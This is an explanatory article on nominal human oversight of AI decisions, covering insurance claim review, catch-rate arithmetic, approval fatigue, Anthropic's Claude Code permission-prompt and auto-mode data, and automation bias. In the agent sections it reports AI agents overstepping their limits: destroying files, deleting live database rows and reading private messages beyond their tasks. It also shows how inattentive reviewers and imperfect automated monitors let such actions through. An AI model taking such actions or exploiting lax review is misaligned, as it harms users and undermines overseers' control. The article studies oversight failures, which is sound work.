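# Nominal human-in-the-loop designs: when people approve AI decisions without judging them

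## What a human in the loop is, and when the role is only nominal

An AI system has a human in the loop when a person must approve, edit or reject its output before it can take effect. Organisations use this arrangement for medical diagnoses, job applications, credit and welfare benefits, and a growing number of laws require it. A system fits this definition whether the person, called the reviewer, examines each case and overrules the system when it errs, or approves every output without judging it.

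A common example is a doctor asking a health insurer to cover a scan. Software compares the request with the plan's rules and the patient's history and recommends paying or refusing. An employee sees the recommendation on a screen, with one button to approve it (even if it is to refuse the claim) and another to reject it, and then the next file comes up. The insurer can truthfully tell the patient that a person made the decision, but the patient can't tell from the letter whether that person opened the file.

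Most US health insurers now have software that could play this part. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a briefing from a health policy research organisation, cites a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states. Of these, 84% reported using AI or machine learning for work that includes prior authorization, the insurer's check before treatment. Insurers are wary of how this sounds. When a congressional committee questioned insurance executives, Cigna's head, David Cordani, said that AI is "never used for a denial", KFF Health News reported.

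State legislatures have responded by requiring human involvement in insurers' decisions to refuse claims. Illinois allows only a "clinical peer" to refuse a claim on grounds of medical necessity, according to KFF. A Georgia law that takes effect in January 2027 bars AI from issuing a refusal before a qualified person has reviewed the case. The AI also may not supersede the clinical peer's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials* (Santiago, 2026) describes a proposal to extend the idea to home, car and flood insurance, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. Utah's new law goes further by requiring insurers to base refusals on a reviewer's independent medical judgment, as RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* explains.

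Utah's rule is harder to check than a rule about who must sign, but it is closer to what patients care about. A reviewer's involvement is substantive when the reviewer's own judgment of the case can and does change the outcome, and nominal when the role formally exists but outcomes do not depend on that judgment.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation usually sort human roles by their position relative to a "loop". *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions. A human in the loop takes an active part in the system's work while it runs. A human on the loop supervises and steps in only when necessary. When humans are out of the loop, the system runs without their direct intervention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human "over" the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.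 It rates control from inside the loop as the strongest and slowest kind, and warns that this control degrades into rubber-stamping as volume rises.

A person's position in the process is a poor guide to what they contribute. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, instead propose a causal question: would the system produce its decision if the person did nothing? If it would not, the person's role is constitutive, because they help make the decision and the process cannot continue without them. If it would, the role is corrective, because the person can change or stop a decision that the system has otherwise already made. In the insurance office, the employee has a constitutive role if a refusal letter goes out only when they click "approve", and a corrective role if letters go out at five o'clock unless they pull one back.

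An older, influential scale of automation places these two arrangements at neighbouring levels. At the fifth level, the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves, and at the sixth, the human has a limited time to veto it. Baum and Laux argue that the two levels differ in kind, which the scale does not reflect. They also show that one person can hold several roles at once. A driver may have to confirm each lane change (constitutive), be able to override the car's choice of route (corrective), and be unable to intervene in emergency braking except by adjusting its sensitivity in advance.

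On this account, a mandatory sign-off always puts a person in the loop, however routine the signature has become, because no decision can take effect without it. Baum and Laux say that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judging, is not an overseer. They conclude that a perfunctory approval step can still be enough to keep a decision from counting as "based solely on automated processing" under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, however, requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, which on their reading calls for someone prepared and able to intervene. An alert person who can veto decisions may protect the public better than an inattentive one who must sign them all.

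Chiodo and colleagues would classify some of these cases differently. They treat the person as an "oracle", a term from computability theory for an outside source that a program consults. A consultation is a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and the power to halt the program with no output does not count. A route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or refuse therefore makes no real query, and they call the driver's role "trivial monitoring". A planner that offers several routes to choose from gives the driver an "endpoint action", and one that consults the driver repeatedly along the way produces "involved interaction". Baum and Laux would count a driver who has to approve the single route as in the loop, while Chiodo and colleagues would place that driver closer to being on the loop.

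For the claims employee, the disagreement depends on what the reject button does. If rejecting a recommended refusal means the insurer pays, the employee has a real choice between two outcomes. If rejecting only returns the file to the queue until somebody approves the refusal, the employee can only delay the outcome. Both classifications describe what a design permits, but an employee who has a real choice may never use it.

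### Why the phrase reassures, and the case against it

"Human in the loop" has different meanings in several fields, three of which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces. In aviation, the human is an operator who prevents unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, it is the person who authorises a consequential act. In machine learning, it is someone whose responses help train the model. A hospital or bank that buys a product with a human in the loop can easily read all three meanings into the term and overestimate the vigilance and authority of the clerk who fills the role.

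Human review appeals to regulators partly because a named person can answer for the decision and an inspector can check that the name is on the file. It is the most commonly proposed safety measure for AI in high-stakes work, according to *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing. Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is the current default, though many expected to move people onto the loop later. One, speaking of the energy industry, hoped to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. Sellers also have a reason to advertise the role. *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026), a marketing study, observes that companies increasingly treat human oversight as a way to build trust.

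Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) think the trust is mostly unearned. The title of their paper, *Humanwashing*, adapts "greenwashing", the practice of making a product sound kinder to the environment than it is. They use the word to mean describing human involvement in a way that puts a system in the best light without disclosing its possible downsides.

Wilson and colleagues also argue that talk of AI decisions slides between two meanings of "in the loop". Engineers who wrote about remote-controlled machines meant a circuit in which sensors send information to a controller, and the controller sends instructions back to the machine. A person in that circuit steers the machine. In ordinary speech, a colleague who keeps you "in the loop" sends you information and normally expects you to do nothing. A person described as being in the loop of an AI decision may therefore only be told about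 it, even though the phrase suggests that they control it.

Wilson and colleagues also point to legal incentives. The GDPR's protections for automated decisions apply only to decisions made solely by machine, so a company may be able to exempt its system by adding a person in any capacity. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which they describe as an incentive to claim a human in the loop without being more explicit.

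Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred studies of people and AI working together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. When the AI alone was better than the people alone, adding people lowered performance.

That evidence is narrower than the charge because it covers only average performance, and protection against rare, severe errors is another reason to keep a reviewer. A reviewer could make decisions on routine claims slightly less accurate and still be worth having for the one refusal in a thousand that would kill a patient. The complaint about the metaphor is weaker than the rest, since plenty of people say "in the loop" without picturing a circuit, and Baum and Laux show that the term can have a precise meaning. Wilson and colleagues' closing advice, to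 ask what effect the human has and what work supports the claim, is more defensible. They say that if the human has no evident effect, it is likely to be humanwashing. But an effect may not be evident because nobody has looked for it, so the advice needs a test to go with it.

### The replacement test

A reviewer's involvement is nominal if the outcomes would have been the same had every AI recommendation been approved automatically. Checking this for past cases doesn't require an experiment, because automatic approval would have made each recommendation the final decision. An insurer, for example, can compare its logs of recommendations and final decisions and count the differences.

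*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses information theory to compute the human's unique share in determining a system's outcomes. For some configurations, if one ignores timing, a human in the loop and a human on the loop have the same share, so a buyer can learn little from the label about how much the human contributes. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a later demonstration of the model, states that adding a human to the loop does not assure meaningful control.

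If the software makes no mistakes in a given month, an excellent reviewer will approve everything, just as a rubber stamp would. Baum and Laux discuss an overseer who rightly leaves a system alone. This overseer changes no output but would have resisted a defective one. Comparing a reviewer with a rubber stamp is therefore informative only over a set of cases that includes some wrong recommendations.

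There is a more serious problem. The test detects change, and change is not the same as judgment.

### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

Suppose the insurer's software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong. Reviewer A rejects 27 of the wrong ones and 3 of the sound ones. Reviewer B, who is behind on the day's quota and has been told to reject something now and then, rejects 30 at random. On average, B will reject fewer than one wrong recommendation and about 29 sound ones.

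The approval rate is the share of all recommendations that the reviewer approves. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound ones that the reviewer rejects. The last column below assumes that a rejection reverses the recommendation, so rejecting a wrong one corrects the decision and rejecting a sound one makes it wrong.

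| | Approval rate | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong outcomes per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamp | 100% | 0% | 0% | 30 |
| Reviewer A | 97% | 90% | 0.3% | 6 |
| Reviewer B | 97% | about 3% | about 3% | about 58 |

Reviewers A and B both approve 97% of recommendations, and both pass the replacement test because each changes 30 outcomes. Yet B leaves the insurer's customers worse off than the stamp would. Only the gap between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate shows the difference between the two reviewers. A is about 290 times as likely to stop a wrong recommendation as a sound one, while B is equally likely to stop either, so B's decisions carry no information about the cases.

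Neither the catch rate nor the approval rate is enough on its own to show whether a reviewer is judging the recommendations. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. One who tosses a coin for each file catches half of the errors but also rejects half of the sound recommendations.

A figure like "97% approved" tempts people to conclude that nobody is checking. The arithmetic does not support that. If $e$ is the share of recommendations that are wrong, $C$ the catch rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, then

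$$\text{approval rate} = 1 - eC - (1-e)F.$$

If $e$ is 3%, a perfect reviewer approves exactly 97% of recommendations, and so does B. A high approval rate alone proves nothing about the reviewer, because the software may be good. The approval rate is more informative when the error rate is known. If 3% of recommendations are wrong and the reviewer approves 99.9%, then for every 1,000 recommendations the reviewer rejects one and catches at most one of the 30 errors.

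The two rates come from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and statistics about telling a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it to human oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well the reviewer can tell wrong decisions from sound ones, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the reviewer wants before acting. A raw score mixes the two. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) objects that studies of AI-assisted decisions mostly report accuracy and agreement with the AI, and that neither reveals whether the system's design has shifted the reviewer's criterion.

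*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out the standard formula for sensitivity, in this section's symbols

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(C) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. Reviewer A scores about 4 and reviewer B scores zero. The formula breaks down when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, and the usual repair is to add half a case to each count and one to each total. That repair needs care when errors are rare. Applied to the stamp, with 30 wrong recommendations and 970 sound ones, it yields a sensitivity of about 1.1 for a device that cannot tell anything from anything. The two plain rates are safer to read.

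The same paper gives the criterion that a reviewer ought to use. The reviewer should reject when the evidence in the file is more than $\beta^*$ times as likely to appear with a wrong recommendation as with a sound one, where

$$\beta^* = \frac{\Pr(\text{sound})}{\Pr(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{\text{value of passing a sound one} + \text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{value of a catch} + \text{cost of a miss}}.$$

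In the insurance example the first fraction is 970/30, or about 32. If approving a wrong recommendation and rejecting a correct one matter equally, the reviewer should overrule the software only on strong evidence, and will have good reason to approve nearly everything. If approving a wrong recommendation matters ten times as much, the threshold falls from about 32 to about 3, and a conscientious reviewer will reject more often. Two competent reviewers with different instructions can therefore have quite different approval rates.

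All of this depends on knowing which 30 recommendations were wrong, and often nobody knows. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of software that selects candidates for job interviews, whose maker supplies minimum selection rates for minority groups as its own standard of fairness. It is unclear whether an employer's reviewer must accept that standard, and without an agreed standard there is no agreed list of errors to catch. The problem is milder in insurance, where doctors disagree about medical necessity and appeals test only the refusals that patients contest. Anyone who publishes a catch rate should therefore say whose standard it was measured against. One way around the problem is to plant known mistakes among the real cases, but this shows only how reviewers handle the kinds of mistake somebody thought to plant.

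### When the reviewer's presence changes the recommendations

So far the 30 wrong recommendations have stayed fixed while the reviewer varied. In practice the recommendations and the reviewer affect each other, because the people who build and buy the software know that a reviewer is there.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that relying on human checks can do harm by discouraging proper testing. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe or incorrect. The providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many of the doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it. In the insurance example, suppose that careful testing would have cut the errors from 30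 to 10, but the insurer skipped it because it had reviewer B. The roughly 58 wrong outcomes with B should then be compared with the 10 that a better-tested system would produce with no reviewer.

Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility that weak oversight could affect the next version of a model, because developers can use people's responses to an AI system to train it further. An approval given without thought would then count as evidence that the recommendation was good.

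Review can also improve the decisions that reach the reviewer. An insurer that knows A will reject badly supported refusals has a reason to stop its software from producing them. If these errors fall from 30 to 2, A will change hardly any outcomes, and A's log will look almost the same as that of a reviewer who approves everything. But the errors might rise again if the insurer dismissed A and told its engineers it had done so.

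The replacement test therefore has two versions, which can give different results. The first compares logs to measure how the reviewer changes recommendations once they arrive. The second removes the reviewer openly and waits for everyone else to adjust, which would also capture the reviewer's influence on recommendations before they arrive, but few organisations would run that trial on live claims. An insurer may be right that a reviewer who rejects few recommendations has this earlier influence. It still needs some evidence that the reviewer would catch a bad recommendation, because engineers who have learned that every recommendation passes have little reason to prepare for a rejection.

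## Approval fatigue: why people stop reading what they approve

People who intend to judge every request often stop doing so as the requests keep coming. Security researchers call this decline in attention approval fatigue. Much of the recent evidence concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages on someone's behalf. Many agents pause before a risky step and show a permission prompt so the user can allow or refuse it. A programmer may answer dozens of these prompts in an afternoon. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, asked 16 agent users about their habits. Only 3 said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts.

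People stop reading what they approve partly because they respond less to what they have seen before. They also tend to miss things that rarely appear, even when their job is to look for them. Reading also takes time, which is wasted on most prompts.

### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that recurs. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) showed 22 people in a brain scanner 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screenshots, six times each in random order. Activity in the visual areas fell steadily over the six viewings. Some other regions responded more strongly to the warnings than to the screenshots, but there too the response to both faded at a similar rate. Activity rose in areas associated with mind wandering.

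Kirwan and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, which tracked people's eyes and mouse cursors, attention to a warning dropped after two or three exposures. The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures.

Some of this is harmless, since people learn little from rereading the same message. Also, the people in the scanner only had to decide whether each image was common in their experience. Permission prompts are worse because the box looks the same every time while the command inside it changes. Someone who has learned to recognise the box may click before noticing what is in it.

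### Why rare errors get through

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, psychologists who study visual search, asked people to look for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of targets when one was present half the time, and 30% when one was present 1% of the time, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

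Experts also miss more when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases as one set, half of which had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the later session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Miss rates can be much higher when targets are rarer still. Players searching for illegal items in a game spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, the Association for Psychological Science reports in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

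*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one (a shift in criterion), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) did not reliably change. Smaller studies found larger criterion shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias, so the true average shift may be smaller.

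Under the formula for $\beta^*$ in the previous section, a shift in this direction is optimal. Take a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad. If half of all requests are bad, the best threshold catches 84% of them and stops 16% of the sound ones. If only 3% are bad and the reviewer's skill is unchanged, the best threshold catches 23% and stops 0.3% of the sound ones. If passing a bad request matters ten times as much as stopping a sound one, the best catch rate at 3% goes back up to 66%. Some low catch rates may therefore come from reviewers who are behaving sensibly given how bad they think each kind of mistake is.

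Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Permission prompts probably work similarly. The programmer clicks "allow", the command runs, nothing breaks, and the next prompt seems a little safer. A mistake whose damage shows up a week later doesn't correct that impression.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 screens. After a quarter of the screens, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect, though they conclude that rarity probably also has some direct effect. This is hard to reconcile with the pooled evidence, because mind wandering should make people worse at telling targets from non-targets,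 rather than just slower to report one. It is a single experiment with simple shapes, but it is consistent with the scanner results on repeated warnings.

Haste also matters. Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) showed that people answer faster when targets are rare, and that many of the resulting misses disappear if they can correct their answer. But the later *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn and notes that it also affects airport screeners and drivers. Being able to correct an answer only helps if the action can wait or be undone. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the cases where they could tell whether the damage was reversible, 40% involved permanent loss.

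### When reading doesn't pay

Even a fully alert person may decide not to read. Economists use the term rational inattention for ignoring information that costs more to take in than it is worth. For a permission prompt, reading pays only if

$$p \times h \times L > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the request is harmful, $h$ the chance that reading it would reveal the harm, $L$ the loss that the reviewer would bear, and $c$ the cost of reading.

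Suppose a programmer would lose two hours of work, or 7,200 seconds, if she approved a harmful command. Reading an approval prompt takes her 20 seconds and reveals the harm half the time. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, reading saves her an average of 1/1,000 × 0.5 × 7,200 = 3.6 seconds per prompt. That is less than the 20 seconds it takes, so she approves without reading. If one command in 50 is harmful, reading saves her an average of 72 seconds, so she reads. She breaks even when one command in 180 is harmful.

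Twenty seconds is a realistic figure. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or refuse an agent's requests. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with an ordinary prompt and 38.6 seconds with a full log of the agent's earlier steps. If each review took 38.6 seconds, the programmer would read the commands only if more than about one in 93 were harmful.

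Under this rule, making an agent safer can increase the harm it does. When one command in 170 is harmful, the programmer reads, catches half of the harmful ones, and lets about 3 through in every 1,000 commands. At one in 200 she stops reading and lets through 5. Real people don't stop reading at an exact point. With enough further improvement, the harm falls again. At one in 1,000, only one harmful command gets through per 1,000 even if she reads nothing. Not reading can be a reasonable choice with a very reliable agent. The danger is greatest when the agent is good enough that people stop reading but still makes mistakes worth catching.

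The rule also counts only the reviewer's own loss. Suppose the same command would destroy 200 hours of her colleagues' work. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, reading each command would save them 360 seconds on average, which is easily worth 20 seconds of her time. But unless she cares about their loss or has to answer for it, she has reason to count only the 3.6 seconds that reading saves her.

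Unclear prompts lower $h$. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run a Python setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. If reading reveals only 5% of harmful commands, it saves 7.2 seconds even when one command in 50 is harmful, and the programmer clicks again. Zhong and colleagues judged that user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports. In 80 of these, commands had gone through on automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt told the user too little to judge the request. (A report could fall under both headings.)

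Hossain and colleagues' experiment shows that even a reviewer who isn't fatigued can fail to judge a request because the prompt leaves out the reason to refuse it. Each volunteer made only 12 decisions, and unsafe requests were common, making up half the total. With an ordinary prompt, volunteers still approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Many of these looked harmless unless the reviewer knew what the agent had done earlier, such as copying private data into the file it now wanted to send. Volunteers who also saw the original instructions and the full log approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests, but took more than twice as long.

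In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use coding agents at work and surveyed 115 more. Participants said that how closely they checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. But the researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

The rule does not explain why someone would miss an obviously dangerous command. A two-second glance might reveal such a command nine times in ten. Even if only one command in 1,000 were harmful, that glance would save the programmer about 6.5 seconds on average, so it would be worth taking. People who miss such commands are probably clicking out of habit.

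### What Claude Code's users approve

The largest body of data on permission prompts comes from Anthropic, whose programming agent, Claude Code, has traditionally asked users before running commands. The company published the data in August 2026 to explain why it was replacing most of these prompts with an automated check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a piece of work.

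Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. As with the insurance reviewers, careful people would produce the same figure if nearly all the commands were safe. The figure for plans shows that users are willing to refuse, but they may reject a plan because they would rather do the work another way. Plans are also more worth reading under the rule above, because bad ones are common and can waste hours. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. The rise since then could come from safer commands as easily as from less careful users.

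By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Those sessions produce no prompts, so the 97% figure understates how much runs without anyone looking.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic also measured a catch rate by planting a known mistake, or seeded error, among ordinary prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running the command.

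The testers caught the command 143 times (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated check blocked it 937 times (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. The remaining figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
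| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the check could have stopped a command, the tester would have added 6 catches to the check's 937, and 110 commands would still have gone through. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, testers would have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands the check missed, or about 16. The commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people too, which makes a human a poor backup for this check.

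Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but it could also have occurred because testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, but its ordinary users refuse 3% of prompts. If testers refused safe commands at that rate, then late in a session they were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a safe one.

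Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because about five testers in six approved the dangerous command even early on. Some may have arrived with the habit of clicking through prompts. The testers also had little reason to care, since the files weren't theirs and $L$ was close to zero. A programmer working on her own project might well be more careful.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that can run for hours without stopping to ask. Its earlier account was more cautious. On 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user authorised, the check missed 17%. Some of those cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so some reviewers do pay attention. Anthropic wrote in March that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. In August it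 still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The tester study shows how an average person performs in an artificial setting, which is little evidence of how a careful reviewer would perform.

### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use, where people do have something to lose. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

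This is weaker evidence than the experiment because nobody assigned people to one mode or the other. Users who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they depend on how often each kind of session gets flagged. Suppose 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones were flagged. Out of 10,000 sessions in each mode, about 6 manual and 7 automated ones would then contain serious harm, and the advantage would disappear. There is no particular reason to think the rates differ that much, but it can't be ruled out from this comparison. The model that graded the sessions may also have used similar criteria for harm to the automated check, which would make the check look better.

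### Shorter sessions with more to catch

People did much better in another study from August 2026. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, such as reading the user's private messages, went beyond those tasks. Yan calls these overreach.

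One group of participants approved or refused every action, blocking 59.6% of the overreach and allowing 94.1% of the necessary actions. Another group first set standing rules for whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never act on each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. That group blocked about 40% of the overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than the first group after statistical adjustment. Yan added people to the rules group late in the study, but the gap was similar without them.

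The rules settled few decisions in advance because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Most of the overreaching actions therefore still triggered prompts, and participants approved 67% of those prompts. People who decided every action individually approved 40% of the same seven actions. Yan's data don't show why the rates differed, partly because people in the rules group saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about. The rules group felt as much in control as everyone else.

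A third group had a model that allowed some actions automatically and passed the rest to the participant. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the people who decided everything themselves. The model passed all seven overreach actions to the participants, so people made those decisions in both groups, and the difference doesn't show that people do better than an automated check. If the model had blocked everything it passed on, it would have stopped all seven, along with 3 of the 11 necessary actions.

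The comparison tests whether people judge better when they have fewer prompts to answer. The third group answered 10 prompts instead of 18 and did no better. Eighteen decisions, which took 142 seconds in all, may be too few for fatigue to set in.

Session length is one of several differences that could explain why Yan's participants caught so much more than Anthropic's testers.

| | Decisions per person | Bad requests | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
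|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | Over 50 in some sessions | One per session | 13.6% | Not published |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 12 | 6 of 12 | 45% | 8% |
| Yan, every action approved individually | 18 | 7 of 18 | 60% | 6% |

Low stakes alone can't explain the gap, since Yan's participants had nothing to lose either. But a far larger share of the requests they saw were bad (7 of 18). At that rate, reading is worth the time even if a mistake wastes less than a minute, and people soon learn that some requests should be refused. Supervising the assistant was also their whole job, whereas Anthropic's testers saw the prompts while working on something else. And a request to "read your private messages" is easier to judge than a line of code. None of the three studies varied only the share of bad requests, as the mammogram study did, so nobody knows how much each difference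 contributes.

The catch rates also depend on what counts as a mistake. One of Yan's seven overreach actions was a call to the airport to confirm the user's flight, which nobody had asked for but few people would mind. Of the people who decided every action individually, 88% approved it. Without that action, their catch rate rises from 60% to 68%.

Yan had also asked everyone beforehand which kinds of action an assistant should never take. Participants in the rules group later approved 24 of the 56 prompts for such actions. Fatigue is unlikely to be the reason, because they had few decisions to make and the prompts were plainly worded. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or assumed that the assistant had a good reason to ask.

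## Automation bias: agreeing with a wrong recommendation after looking at it

A reviewer can read the whole file and still approve a recommendation that the file contradicts. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation over other evidence or one's own judgment. The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to help reviewers "remain aware" of this bias. It is the only psychological bias the Act names, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

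### What counts as automation bias

Suppose the insurer's software recommends refusing a scan, but the doctor's letter mentions a symptom that qualifies the patient under the plan. An employee who has processed a hundred similar files and clicks "approve" without opening the letter shows approval fatigue. A supervisor who should check a sample of the software's decisions each week, but has stopped because the earlier ones were always right, is complacent. An employee who reads the letter, notices the symptom and approves the refusal anyway, assuming there must be a reason for the recommendation, shows automation bias.

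Real cases are often less clear. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), an influential 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey explained both complacency and automation bias as problems of attention, and found that people skip their own checks more often under mental load. An approval log doesn't show whether the employee never opened the letter or read it and deferred. The difference matters because sending people fewer requests may help those who have stopped looking but not those who look and still defer.

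Following a wrong recommendation can also be reasonable. Suppose the software is right on 90% of files, the employee working alone is right on 70%, and their errors are unrelated. In every 100 files they will disagree on 34, and the software will be right on 27 of those. If she can't tell which 27, she should side with the software every time. She will then be right on 90% of files instead of 70%, but her catch rate will be zero. Reasonable trust in more accurate software can therefore make a reviewer's involvement nominal. Deferring to the software becomes automation bias when she has evidence that ought to outweigh its record, such as the symptom in the letter.

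### Errors of omission and commission

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some students also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event that the gauges showed. Students with the aid responded to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. Mosier and Skitka call this an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. On six other occasions the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted. Following such a recommendation is an error of commission, and students did so about 65% of the time. Justified trust can't explain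 these errors, because the students knew which source was better. Some of them may never have checked the gauges, however.

Airline pilots also made both kinds of error in a related simulator study. When a false message reported an engine fire, they shut the engine down even though the other indicators showed no fire. About two-thirds later remembered another sign of fire that had not been there. A reviewer's sincere account of why they agreed with the machine may therefore be wrong.

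A required approval mainly exposes reviewers to errors of commission, because every case reaches them with a recommendation attached. Errors of omission become more likely when the software also chooses which cases people see. If the insurer's employees receive only the claims the software marks as doubtful, they have little reason to search the others for mistakes.

### Anchoring

A recommendation can also change what the reviewer believes is the right answer. Anchoring is the tendency of later judgments to shift toward a number or opinion seen first. In a demonstration Tversky and Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, even though the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

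An AI recommendation is a far more plausible anchor than a wheel. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with an AI system's decision more often when they see it before forming their own. In an experiment that Time (2026) describes, people who had enough time for the task did worse if they used AI early, partly because they narrowed their thinking too soon and kept to the model's initial framing. Those who used it after thinking the problem through engaged more with opposing views. Someone who is anchored may sincerely feel that they considered the case and happened to agree.

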